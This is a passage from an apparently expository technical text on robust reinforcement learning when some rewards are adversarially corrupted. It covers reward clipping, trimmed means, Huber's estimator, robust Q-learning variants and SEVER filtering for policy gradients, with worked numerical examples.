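Even without an adversary, well-centred clipping can rank actions wrongly. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.04, while action B gives 20 once every 400 rounds on average and otherwise 0. B's mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 1, so the rule for 1% corruption sets the clipping distance at about 10. Clipping to [−10,10] reduces each reward of 20 to 10 and lowers B's average to 0.025. The learner then prefers A and loses 0.01 per round on average, however much data it collects.

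Doubling the clipping distance would preserve B's payouts, but if 1% of rewards were false, they could then shift an average by 0.2, twenty times the difference between the actions. A trimmed mean does not help either. For ε = 0.01, the version Maity and Mitra use cuts off at least the top 12% of values, which include all of B's payouts, so it would estimate B's average reward as 0.

If 1% of payouts are false, they could look just like B's rare clean ones. Each average can be off by up to 0.2, so a designer can be sure of the ranking only if the true means differ by more than 0.4. For smaller differences, the designer needs more information about the clean rewards, such as a separate record of large payouts that the adversary cannot alter.

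### Clipping single steps in long episodes

Suppose an episode has H steps and the learner clips every reward to [0,1]. An adversary who controls the whole episode can still change its total reward by H, by turning a reward of 1 into 0 at every step. If the adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the episodes, the average total can be wrong by εH. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the error is 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Clipping the total to [0,100] would not help, since the false total of 0 is in that range.

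The same factor appears in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which episodes end at random. Even when false rewards are limited to [0,1], their bound on the squared error of the predicted values grows with the effective horizon, a length that with high probability no episode exceeds. With γ = 0.99, 10,000 episodes and an allowed 5% chance that some episode runs longer, the effective horizon is about 1,200 steps, although the average episode lasts about 100.

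When rewards have no known range, clipping their total can leave a much smaller error than clipping each reward. Suppose the reward at each of 100 steps has standard deviation σ = 1, and ε = 0.01. Clipping each reward at the best distance from its mean leaves an error of up to 0.2 per step, or up to 20 in total. If the noise at different steps is independent, the total has a standard deviation of 10, so clipping it at a distance of 100 from its mean leaves an error of at most 2.

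This advantage disappears if the rewards in an episode rise and fall together, because the standard deviation of the total is then close to 100. Clipping totals also requires a rough estimate of the mean total, which changes as the policy improves.

### Reward clipping in deep Q-networks

Many practitioners know reward clipping as a way to stabilise training. Mnih and colleagues (2015) used it in the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. They trained DQN with the same settings on many Atari games that score on very different scales, so they clipped all rewards to [−1, 1]. For example, rewards in Pong lie between −1 and 1, while eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

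Large rewards can destabilise a neural network because they cause large updates, which can damage what the network has already learned. In the analysis by van Hasselt and colleagues, doubling the values that a network must predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers.

Unlike a clip to the known range, DQN's clip changes clean rewards. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100 in Ms. Pac-Man. After clipping, both are worth 1, so the learner maximises how often it scores instead of how many points it earns. If it has time to reach either one cherry or two dots, the cherry earns 100 points and the dots earn 20, but the clipped rewards are 1 for the cherry and 2 for the dots.

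van Hasselt and colleagues consider this a good heuristic for Atari games but not for other tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes policies that make sense under the clipped rewards but are clearly worse under the true ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that clipping can hide important trade-offs in healthcare, drone control and network optimisation. If a mild side effect has a reward of −1 and a death has a reward of −1,000, for example, a clip at −1 makes them equally bad.

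The DQN clip limits the effect of false rewards by turning a reward of −10⁸ into −1. But a designer who uses a standard implementation with such a clip should check how it affects the clean rewards before relying on it as a defence.

Methods that replaced clipping to keep training stable do not necessarily protect against false rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues' Pop-Art keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of the values a network must predict, and uses it to rescale those values. It also adjusts the network's last layer so that the rescaling doesn't change its predictions. With an update rate of 0.0001, no rescaled value can exceed 100 in magnitude.

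But the learner multiplies back by the estimated spread to get its prediction, so a false value of one million still has its full effect on the prediction. It also raises the estimated spread from about 1 to about 10,000. Updates to the lower layers shrink with the square of the spread, so those layers almost stop learning. The estimated spread takes well over 100,000 further updates to return to normal.

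*Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adopts another alternative from earlier work and compresses values to roughly their square roots. A cherry remains worth more than a dot, but a false reward of −10⁸ still counts as a penalty of at least about 10,000.

### Heavy-tailed rewards without an adversary

Some clean rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are common enough to make an ordinary average unreliable. Examples include stock prices, transmission times in wireless networks and the running times of problem-solving programs (Cayci and Eryilmaz, *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, 2023). Methods for such rewards also cut off extreme values, but they assume that every reward is clean, and an adversary can exploit that assumption.

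Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analysed a truncated mean, which replaces rewards beyond a cut-off with 0. They proved that a finite variance is enough for a bandit to achieve regret of the same order as with bounded rewards. If the average squared reward is at most u, the cut-off for the tth reward is

√(ut/log(1/δ))

The cut-off increases with t so that the error from the missing tails eventually vanishes. With u = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is about 47 at the 10,000th reward and 470 at the millionth. Clean rewards exceed the cut-off less and less often as it grows. But an adversary that controls 1% of the rewards can set each of them just below the cut-off, shifting the average by about 0.3 after 10,000 rewards and by 3 after a million, so more data makes the estimate worse.

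The remedy is to stop raising the cut-off once it reaches the best distance for the corrupted fraction, as the method of Wu and colleagues does. They tested it on five arms with means from 0 to 100, over 100,000 rounds, and replaced between 2% and 10% of the rewards with noise that had a standard deviation of 50. As the corrupted fraction rose, the regret of an earlier method with cut-offs designed only for heavy tails increased sharply, while their method was much less affected. In all their experiments, the version that first estimated a centre had lower regret than the one that truncated around zero.

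Bubeck and colleagues also point out that truncating rewards around zero has a drawback even without corruption, because adding the same constant to all rewards can change which arms the learner chooses. They offer median-of-means as an alternative, in which the learner divides its data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) names truncation and median-of-means as the two main principles for handling heavy-tailed noise.

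The median-of-means also fails when a constant fraction of the rewards is corrupted, at least with the block size chosen for clean data. For 10,000 rewards and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 37 blocks of 270 rewards. If 1% of the rewards are corrupted, each block has about a 7% chance of containing none of them, so around 34 or 35 of the 37 block averages are wrong, and the adversary can set their median to any value.

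Cayci and Eryilmaz modify temporal difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy step by step, so that it skips any update larger than a limit that increases over time. They call this dynamic gradient clipping. In an example with 64 states and noise of infinite variance, the modified method converged, while the ordinary method's error did not shrink and sometimes grew.

In one version of the method, the limit at step t is t and the step size is proportional to 1/t. Their product is constant, so a false reward just within the limit can move the weights as far at step one million as at step ten. With γ = 0.9 and four features, the formulas allow a move of at least 40 before the algorithm pulls the weights back into a fixed region. Clean rewards rarely cause such moves late in a run, but an adversary that corrupts a constant share of the steps can keep causing them.

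An algorithm that handles both heavy-tailed rewards and corruption needs a clipping limit that depends on the corrupted fraction. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) proves lower bounds indicating that heavy-tailed rewards with unbounded corruption are harder to learn from than heavy-tailed rewards alone. Its algorithm, HuberUCB, replaces the ordinary average with Huber's estimator, which reduces the influence of values far from an estimated centre. HuberUCB achieves nearly the best possible regret.

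### Choosing between clipping and robust estimation

The error column gives the part of the error in one average that more data cannot remove, leaving out constants.

| Situation | Method | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rewards have a known range narrower than σ/√ε | Clip to the range | Range × ε |
| Clean rewards have a known but much wider range | Trimmed mean, or a tighter clip if the centre and σ are known | σ√ε |
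| No known range, but good prior values for the centre, σ and ε | Clip at a distance of σ/√ε from the centre | σ√ε |
| No known range and no reliable centre | Trimmed mean, or estimate a centre and then truncate | σ√ε |
| Known range, and a fixed number of false rewards of any size | Clip, then use a method for a limited total C | None, as the share of false rewards shrinks |
| Heavy-tailed rewards and no adversary | Truncated mean with a growing cut-off, or median-of-means | None |
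| Small alterations to all rewards, within the clean range | Wider error margins, since clipping and trimming do not remove the shift | Average size of the alterations |
| Many features to average together, with unbounded corruption | Filtering, because errors from clipping each feature separately add up | Depends on the method |

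## Estimating a mean reward when some rewards are arbitrary

If clean rewards have no known range and the designer has no good guess at their centre, the learner must set its clipping limits using partly corrupted data. This can work because an adversary who controls 1% of the rewards can change only that 1%, however extreme it makes them. A limit defined by rank, such as the level that 9% of the rewards exceed, therefore moves only a little.

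### The trimmed mean step by step

Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean takes M rewards, an assumed corruption fraction ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. Maity and Mitra, who built it into Q-learning in 2024, give this procedure:

1. Split the rewards into two equal halves, a calibration half and an averaging half.
2. Calculate the trimming fraction ζ = 8ε + 24 log(4/δ)/M.
3. Sort the calibration half and count ζM/2 values in from each end to find the lower and upper cut-offs.
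4. In the averaging half, replace every value outside the cut-offs with the nearer cut-off, then average the whole half.

For M = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, ζ is 0.08 + 0.014 = 0.094, so the cut-offs are about the 472nd lowest and the 472nd highest of the 5,000 calibration values.

The procedure clips rewards at limits learned from the data, so the designer does not need to know the limits in advance. If clean rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 1, the limits are near 98.7 and 101.3.

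In this example the adversary can falsify 100 rewards. If it puts them all in the calibration half, at least 372 of the 472 highest values there are still clean, so the upper cut-off cannot exceed the 372nd highest clean value. About 7.4% of clean rewards reach that level, which for any distribution puts it at most about 3.5σ above the mean. If the adversary puts the false rewards in the averaging half instead, the learner moves any extreme ones to the cut-offs before averaging.

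The split keeps the cut-offs independent of the clean values in the averaging half. Once the cut-offs are fixed, the clean part of the average consists of independent values in a fixed range, so the usual formulas for sampling error apply.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate is at most a constant times

σ(√ε + √(log(4/δ)/M))

In the example this is σ(0.1 + 0.024), so more data would barely help. The theorem requires ε to be below 1/16. At ε = 1/16, 8ε is one half, and the two cut-offs would meet at the median.

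The formula for ζ also implies a minimum sample size. With ε = 1%, the lower cut-off is below the upper one only if M exceeds about 57 log(4/δ), which is roughly 340 rewards for δ = 1%.

Much of the error can come from the trimming itself. Suppose the reward is the amount a customer spends, and it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which has a long upper tail. With the settings above and no corruption, the trimmed mean settles at about 0.91, because the values cut from the upper tail are much farther from the mean than those cut from the lower tail. An adversary with 100 false rewards can move it to about 0.87 or 0.96. If the distribution is symmetric, the effects of trimming the two tails cancel.

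### Why the remaining error is of order √ε

No other estimator can do fundamentally better when the designer knows only the variance. Suppose an action's clean rewards are all 0 in environment A. In environment B, they are 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so their mean is 0.1 and their variance is just under 1. The adversary may replace each reward with probability 1%. In A, it always writes 10, and in B, it writes a fresh draw from the clean distribution, which leaves the distribution of recorded rewards unchanged.

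In both environments, the learner sees a 10 in 1% of rounds and a 0 in the rest. It cannot determine whether the mean is 0 or 0.1, however much data it collects, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two environments. For other values of σ and ε, the rare reward is σ/√ε and the means differ by σ√ε.

Maity and Mitra (2025; ICML 2026) use a pair of indistinguishable environments to prove a similar limit for Q-learning. For any method, there is an environment in which the final table is wrong by at least a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1/4. If the single action in the example repeats forever with γ = 0.99, its value is 0 in A and 10 in B. The limit holds even if a simulator gives the learner a reward for every state–action pair at every step.

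This example is impossible if clean rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The rare reward can then be at most 1, so the two means differ by at most 0.01 instead of 0.1. That is why the unavoidable error is proportional to ε when rewards are bounded and to √ε when only their variance is known.

Knowing the shape of the distribution can help as much as knowing its range. If clean rewards are normally distributed, they almost never fall ten standard deviations from the mean, so the learner can ignore rewards that far out with almost no effect on the accuracy of its estimate.

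### Huber's estimator and the median in bandits

Basu and colleagues motivate their bandit algorithm, HuberUCB, with a beekeeper who chooses among treatments for parasitic mites and counts the fallen mites by hand. Poisson-distributed counts with an average of 100 would have a standard deviation of 10, but a field study reported a standard deviation of more than 200. Miscounting and real extreme values could both explain the difference, so the algorithm has to handle both.

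The algorithm uses Huber's estimator. For a candidate estimate θ, each reward contributes its difference from θ, limited to the range from −β to β. The estimate is the θ at which the contributions add up to zero. Suppose 99 rewards are 0, one false reward is a million, and β = 4. The false reward contributes 4 and each of the others contributes −θ, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. The ordinary mean is 10,000. A very large β gives the ordinary mean, and a very small one gives something close to the median.

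HuberUCB adds an error margin to each arm's estimate and chooses the arm with the highest total. The designer must know ε and the variance of each arm's clean rewards. The method also requires that ε be below about 1/5 and that the corruption not depend on the learner's past choices.

Choosing β involves the same compromise as choosing a clipping distance. If the rewards are skewed, the estimator has a bias of up to 2σ²/β, while the false rewards add an error of roughly 2βε. With ε = 1% and β = 10σ, the bias is up to 0.2σ and the false rewards add about 0.2σ.

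Corruption also makes it harder to tell arms apart. If an arm's mean is Δ below the best, the relevant difference becomes

Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ

With ε = 1% and Δ = 0.1σ, the reduced difference is 0.079σ. The number of times HuberUCB tries an inferior arm depends on the inverse square of the difference, so it rises by about 60%. Basu and colleagues found the same reduced difference in a lower bound for rewards with two possible values. With skewed rewards, the learner must also add the bias to its margin, so it may be unable to separate arms that the formula suggests it could, as in the extreme case of environments A and B.

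Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, replace Huber's estimator with the median and assume normal rewards with a known variance. A normal distribution is symmetric, so its median equals its mean. If 1% of the rewards are false and all of them are very high, the median of the records is the clean value at the 50.5th percentile, which is only 0.013σ above the true mean. The adversary can pull another arm's median down by the same amount, so two arms must differ by more than

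Δₘᵢₙ = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. The required difference is 0.025σ for 1% corruption, 0.28σ for 10% and 1.9σ for 40%. If the difference is smaller, the adversary can make an inferior arm's records consistent with the best arm's mean, and no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows only as log T.

For each arm, CRIMED measures how hard it is to reconcile the arm's median with the best arm's under the most damaging corruption. It multiplies this by the arm's number of observations, adds the logarithm of that number, and pulls the arm with the lowest total. As T grows, CRIMED's regret matches the lower bound exactly for any known ε below one half, provided every inferior arm trails the best by more than Δₘᵢₙ.

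CRIMED starts by trying every arm a fixed number of times, which is about 110 times each when there are 10,000 rounds and 1% corruption. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that this phase is necessary only for their proof. In their experiments, a version that started with one trial per arm had lower regret.

A designer who does not want to assume normally distributed rewards can change the goal. Altschuler and colleagues look for the arm with the largest median reward, so they do not need the median to equal the mean. This goal is suitable for increasing a typical visitor's reading time on a site, but not for increasing clicks, because the median number of clicks is usually 0.

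### Q-learning with a simulator

Ordinary Q-learning uses each new reward directly in its update, so one arbitrary reward can shift its value estimates by any amount. Maity and Mitra's 2024 method keeps all the rewards recorded for each state–action pair and uses their trimmed mean in the update. A simulator supplies a new reward and next state for every pair at every iteration.

The trimmed mean has to be accurate for every pair at every iteration, which means 500,000 estimates with 50 pairs and 10,000 iterations. To keep the overall chance of failure below 5%, the method sets δ, the chance of failure allowed for each estimate, to 0.00000005. Making δ this small increases the error only moderately, because the error depends on the square root of log(1/δ).

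A second threshold clips the trimmed mean itself to guard against the remaining failures. Otherwise, a huge value in one entry would spread, because the updates for earlier states use the largest entry in the next state. Clipping keeps every entry in the table below a constant times r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the limit on clean rewards. The proof relies on this bound on the entries because it treats the random next states as noise of bounded size.

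The second threshold's fixed early limit applies for only 37 iterations in this example, but with ε = 1% and such a small δ, the formula for ζ gives cut-offs in the wrong order until about iteration 1,040. A program would need a substitute until then, such as the median. Errors from this period have little effect on the final table, because the step size shrinks an error present after 1,000 iterations by a factor of about 4,000 by iteration 10,000.

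Corruption contributes a final error of r̄√ε/(1 − γ), up to a constant. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a value is a sum of discounted rewards, so an error of 0.1 in every mean reward becomes an error of 1 in the value when γ = 0.9 and 10 when γ = 0.99. The same method works when the clean rewards are unbounded, if r̄ is the larger of σ and a known bound on the mean rewards.

### Learning from one state–action pair at a time

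Most learners have no simulator and observe only the pair they have just visited. The 2025 method handles this case under Huber contamination by updating one entry per step, using the trimmed mean of the rewards recorded for that pair.

The method replaces all reward estimates with 0 during a burn-in period, so that every pair has enough data before its estimate is used. The length of this period is inversely proportional to λ, the share of steps spent on the least-visited pair. With 50 equally visited pairs, a run of a million steps and a 5% chance of failure, the burn-in takes about 66,000 steps. If the least-visited pair accounted for only 0.1% of steps, the burn-in would take 1.3 million steps, longer than the whole run.

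After the burn-in, the method accepts an estimate only if it lies within a threshold, and otherwise uses 0. Setting this threshold requires limits on the means and variances of the clean rewards, which the designer may not know. Maity and Mitra solve this with a threshold that grows with time t, for example in proportion to t or t². The threshold eventually exceeds the true scale of the rewards, whatever that scale is, and the method then stops rejecting good estimates.

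A growing threshold gives less protection when the trimmed mean fails, so the method must use a much smaller δ to make failures rarer. In the example with 50 equally visited pairs, this lengthens the burn-in from about 66,000 to 189,000 steps. By then a threshold proportional to t is at least 189,000, so for most rewards the method never has to wait for the threshold to grow large enough. The designer still has to supply ε and λ.

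The corruption term in the 2025 bound is σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)). With σ = 1, ε = 1%, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.001, this term is 1,000, ignoring constant factors, whereas the lower bound is of order 1. If mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, all values lie between −10 and 10, so a bound of 1,000 is uninformative.

### Updating the table in batches

Maity and Mitra's 2026 method removes the factor 1/λ from the corruption term. It divides the run into epochs and keeps the table fixed within each one. For every pair, it collects the rewards and the table's values for the next states it observes. At the end of the epoch, it takes a trimmed mean of the rewards and a clipped mean of the next-state values, and uses them to update the whole table once.

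A million steps with γ = 0.9 give 277 epochs of about 3,600 steps. Each update moves an entry about halfway to its new target, which is possible because each target averages many observations instead of using a single noisy one.

The adversary may also falsify next states, and may corrupt a reward and its next state together, for example if one faulty message carries both. Clipping the next-state values limits the damage from false next states.

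Rare pairs slow learning, as they do without an adversary. The sampling error is proportional to 1/√(λT), so a pair that appears a hundred times less often needs a run a hundred times longer for the same error. The proof also requires every epoch to contain many visits to every pair. For 50 equally visited pairs, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof's conditions hold only after about 29 million steps. The 2025 guarantee applies after about 56,000 steps in the same setting, though its corruption term is larger.

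The trimming is heavier too. Under Huber contamination the number of false rewards is random, so the method allows for more of them than expected. Its trimming fraction is

ζ = 12ε + 152 log(8/δ)/M

For M = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, it cuts off 22% at each end instead of 9.4%. The lower cut-off stays below the upper one only if ε is below about 4%.

In simulations with up to 2% of rewards replaced by −10⁸, the method remained stable and ended near the correct values. Maity and Mitra also report stable results with 20% corruption, where the formula for ζ gives no usable cut-offs. Some of their epochs were also much shorter than the theorem requires. In one test, on a grid with 4,000 state–action pairs, the longest epoch was 10,000 steps, an average of 2.5 visits per pair, while the theorem would require more than six million steps. These results are encouraging for the method but do not test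 the theorem's guarantee.

### Pooling results from many learners

A company might train the same policy on thousands of devices, some of which an attacker controls. Maity and Mitra study this case, which they call federated Q-learning, in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026). Here ε is the fraction of corrupted learners, not of corrupted rewards. The other learners receive only clean rewards, which lie in a known range.

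During each epoch, every learner averages its own rewards and next-state values and sends the results to a server. For each state–action pair, the server takes a trimmed mean across the learners and updates a shared table.

The corruption term now shrinks as data accumulate. If each honest learner averages 10,000 rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the honest averages differ from one another by about 0.01. The server replaces any reported average far outside this spread with a cut-off value near the honest averages. If 1% of the learners are corrupted, they can therefore shift the result by on the order of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If 1% of every learner's rewards were false instead, all the averages could be biased in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

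For N learners with T steps each, the error is of order 1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT), ignoring logarithms and factors of 1/(1 − γ). Maity and Mitra prove that an error of order ε/√T is unavoidable, because corrupted learners can send messages that stay within the normal spread of honest learners' messages.

Some learners may never visit certain states. For each state-action pair, the method then needs a large enough group of learners that visited it, with at most a fraction ε of that group corrupted. A low corruption rate across all learners is not enough, since an attacker might control most of the few that reach a rare state.

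In a test with 2,000 learners, two corrupted ones were enough to make an ordinary average useless. With the trimmed mean, learning remained stable when 20 were corrupted. Maity and Mitra also tried four attacks with five corrupted learners: an extreme constant, the honest average reversed and magnified, a small shift of one standard deviation, and an extreme value with its sign chosen to do the most damage. The final errors were almost the same under all four attacks.

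The table compares the four versions of robust Q-learning. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards.

| Version | Data at each step | What the adversary corrupts | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 2024 | Every pair | Up to a fraction ε of the iterations so far | √ε/(1 − γ) |
| One pair at a time, 2025 | One pair | Each reward with probability ε | √ε/(λ(1 − γ)) |
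| Batched, 2026 | One pair | Each reward and each next state with probability ε | The larger of √ε/(1 − γ) and ε/(1 − γ)² |
| Federated, 2026 | One pair per learner | A fraction ε of the learners | ε/((1 − γ)^(5/2)√(λT)) |

### Storage and correlated data

Computing a trimmed mean requires the individual rewards, not just a running total. With 50 pairs and 10,000 iterations, the 2024 method eventually stores 500,000 rewards, and it must find new cut-offs at every iteration. The batched method can discard its data after each epoch.

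Huber's estimator takes a similar amount of computation. Recomputing it from scratch after each of a million rewards means processing about 500 billion values. Basu and colleagues recompute the estimate in full only when the number of rewards is a power of two, and use a quick approximation in between. The full recomputations then process about a million values in total, and the regret guarantee stays of the same order.

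The theorems for the trimmed mean assume independent observations, but successive steps of a real run are dependent. The 2025 and federated methods handle this by keeping only one step in every τ, with τ large enough that the kept steps are almost independent. This can waste a lot of data. In a federated test with six states, the theoretical τ was 140, which left 60 of each learner's 8,400 steps and gave an error of 4.98. Using all 8,400 gave an error of 0.02. The theoretical τ is therefore best treated as a device for the proof, and smaller values are worth testing.

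### Setting ε too high or too low

All these methods need a value for ε, which cannot be estimated from the records alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no method can give a valid confidence interval for the clean mean without an upper limit on the corruption probability. In the example of environments A and B, a designer who sees a reward of 10 in 1% of rounds could conclude that the mean is 0.1 if all the rewards are clean, but not if 1% may be false. The limit has to come from outside the data, such as from an audit that compares a random sample of rewards with trusted records.

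Overestimating ε is safe but reduces accuracy. If the designer uses any upper limit on ε, Maity and Mitra's 2025 guarantee still holds with that limit in place of the true value. In the spending example, where the true mean is 1, the trimmed mean on clean data is 0.91 with ε set to 1%, 0.74 at 4%, and 0.69 at 6%, which is practically the median. With CRIMED, raising ε from 1% to 10% increases the smallest difference it can reliably detect from 0.025σ to 0.28σ.

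If ε is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, but the trimmed mean does not fail immediately. With ε set to 1% and 10,000 rewards, the upper cut-off is the 472nd highest calibration value. An adversary who chooses which rewards to falsify needs 472 false values in the calibration half to control that cut-off and at least one more in the averaging half to exploit it, or 4.7% of all the rewards. If the false rewards are chosen at random, the adversary needs about 9.4%.

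Beyond that point the error has no limit. If the 473 false rewards are all a billion, the upper cut-off is also a billion, and the one false reward in the averaging half raises the estimate by 200,000. If ε were set to 0.1%, just 113 well-placed false rewards, or 1.1% of the data, could make the error unlimited. When the corruption fraction is uncertain, a value of ε near the top of the plausible range is therefore better, provided that the cut-offs remain well apart.

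## Removing corrupted episodes from policy gradients

The robust versions of Q-learning estimate one number at a time. Many practical learners instead use policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a policy directly and keep no table of values. After a batch of episodes, such a method uses the rewards to calculate a vector for each episode, with one component per parameter, that shows how to change the policy. It then averages the vectors and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. A neural network can have millions of parameters, and in that many dimensions an adversary can shift the average a long way without any single vector looking extreme.

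### Why vectors are harder to average than numbers

Suppose the d components of a clean vector are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length is the sum of d squares that average 1 each, so the length is close to √d. For d = 10,000, almost all clean vectors have lengths between 98 and 102.

A designer who clips or removes long vectors must therefore allow lengths of about 100. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) uses a similar removal rule as a first step, and it must also keep points out to a distance of order √d. An adversary who controls 1% of the vectors can give them all a length of 100 and the same direction. This moves the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1, or ε√d in general, which is enough to reverse the average's direction if the true average is shorter than 1.

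Clipping each component separately does not help. If the adversary's direction is spread evenly over all 10,000 components, a false vector of length 100 has the value 1 in each, only one standard deviation from the mean. Each component's average moves by 0.01, so the total error has length √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that taking the median of each component can also leave an error of order ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can leave an error of the same order.

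The false vectors stand out only along the direction they share, where their value is 100 and clean vectors have values around 1. A scalar trimmed mean in that direction would remove them, but the designer does not know the direction, and the number of directions to check grows exponentially with d.

Filtering finds the direction from the variance. If a fraction ε of the vectors moves the average by δ in some direction, those vectors must lie about δ/ε away from the mean in that direction. They therefore add about

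ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. For δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this adds 100 to a clean variance of 1. A standard calculation finds the direction of greatest variance without trying directions one by one. If the variance there is close to what clean data would produce, the average is accurate enough to use. Otherwise, the filter removes vectors that lie far out in that direction and repeats the calculation.

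Some false vectors will remain, but they do little harm. For example, if 10,000 of a million vectors are false, each with a length of 100 and a random direction, no method can identify them, but they nearly cancel and move the average by only about 0.01.

For ε = 0.01 and leaving out constants, the errors are as follows.

| Dimensions d | Length of a clean vector | Error with a limit on length, ε√d | Error after filtering, ε√log(1/ε) |
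|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 |

The last column applies only when the clean vectors have a known variance and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If the designer knows only that the variance in every direction is at most σ², the error after filtering is of order σ√ε, which is 0.1 for σ = 1. Diakonikolas and Kane show that neither rate can be improved by more than a constant factor.

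The amount of data needed grows with d, even though the error does not. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) proves the first rate for about d/ε² vectors and the second for about d/ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, those are 100 million and one million vectors, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the paper's simulations, the errors of earlier methods grew with the dimension, while the filter's error was almost the same as ordinary sampling error. The filter needed tuning because a direct implementation of the original version removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

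### Natural policy gradient as repeated regression

Zhang and colleagues brought filtering to natural policy gradient. They assume that the value of an action under any policy is linear in d known features:

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

The feature vector φ(s,a) has a length of at most 1, and the weight vector w has a length of at most W. The policy chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)), where θ holds the policy's parameters. Each iteration has three steps:

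1. Run M episodes with the current policy. Each episode supplies the features x of one state–action pair and the total reward y that followed it.
2. Find the weights w for which w·x best predicts y, by least squares.
3. Add ηw to θ, where η is a step size.

The third step makes actions with higher predicted values more likely. In the news example, the science report had a value of 0.85 and the celebrity quiz 0.69. With η = 1, one iteration multiplies the odds of choosing the report over the quiz by e^0.16, or about 1.17. If the predictions stay the same, ten iterations take the odds from even to about 5 to 1. At the end, the method returns a mixture that picks one of its past policies at random.

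The rewards affect the policy only through the regression in step 2, so the rest of the algorithm needs no protection if the regression stays accurate. In a corrupted episode, the adversary can supply any features and any total reward.

### How regression error becomes policy error

Let eₜ be the mean squared error of the predicted values in iteration t. After N iterations with A possible actions, the average optimality gap is at most

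(W/(1 − γ))√(2 log A/N) + average of √(4Aκeₜ/(1 − γ)³)

The first term shrinks with more iterations. The second contains a square root because eₜ is a squared error, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical prediction error of 0.1.

The factor κ measures how well the learner's starting distribution covers the states the best policy visits. It is needed because a regression can be accurate on the learner's data but wrong elsewhere. If the best policy spends half its time in a state that supplies only 1% of the data, κ is at least 50, and the second term is about seven times as large as with κ = 1.

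When false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, ordinary least squares already limits the damage. With high probability no episode runs longer than the effective horizon H, so no false total exceeds H. The features and weights are bounded too, so each false episode has only a limited pull on the fit. A fraction ε of them adds at most about 4(W² + WH)ε to the squared error. The number of features does not appear, because every feature vector has a length of at most 1, whatever d is. Taking the square root gives the optimality gap:

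W√(Aκε/(1 − γ)³)

Zhang and colleagues call this a natural robustness of the method, since it needs no change to the algorithm and no knowledge of ε.

The square root also means that the adversary's best timing is to spread its corruption evenly. Suppose the learner runs 100 iterations and the adversary can corrupt 1% of all episodes. If it spreads the corruption evenly, the square root of the corrupted fraction is 0.1 in every iteration. If it corrupts one whole iteration instead, the square root is 1 in that iteration and 0 in the others, which averages 0.01. A fully corrupted iteration does limited harm because the norm of the fitted weights can't exceed W.

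### The filter, line by line

Unbounded rewards break this argument, because a single false total can pull the weights as far as the limit W allows. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace least squares with SEVER, a general method from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*. The resulting algorithm is called filtered policy gradient. For one batch of episodes, the filter works like this:

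1. Start with the set S of all M episodes.
2. Fit w to the episodes in S by ordinary least squares.
3. For each episode in S, calculate the gradient of its squared error, −2(y − w·x)x. This vector shows how strongly, and in which direction, the episode pulls on the weights.
4. Subtract the average gradient from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix with d columns.
5. Find the matrix's top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
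6. Give each episode a score τ, the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
7. If the average score is below a threshold based on the variance expected of clean data, stop and return w.
8. Otherwise, draw a number between 0 and the highest score at random, remove every episode that scores at least that much, and return to step 2.

Suppose there are 100 episodes with a single feature that always equals 1, so the regression estimates a mean. If 99 totals are 0 and one false total is 1,000, the first fit is w = 10. Each clean episode has a gradient of 20 and the false one has −1,980, so the scores are 400 and about 3.9 million. An episode's chance of removal is its score divided by the highest score. The filter is therefore certain to remove the false episode and has about a 0.01% chance of removing the clean ones with it. The second fit gives w = 0, all scores are 0, and the filter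 stops.

When the corruption is less obvious, the filter also removes clean episodes. As long as the average score is above the threshold, it removes at least as many corrupted episodes as clean ones on average. For ε = 0.01, the proof implies that, with probability at least 90%, the filter discards at most 11% of the data in total.

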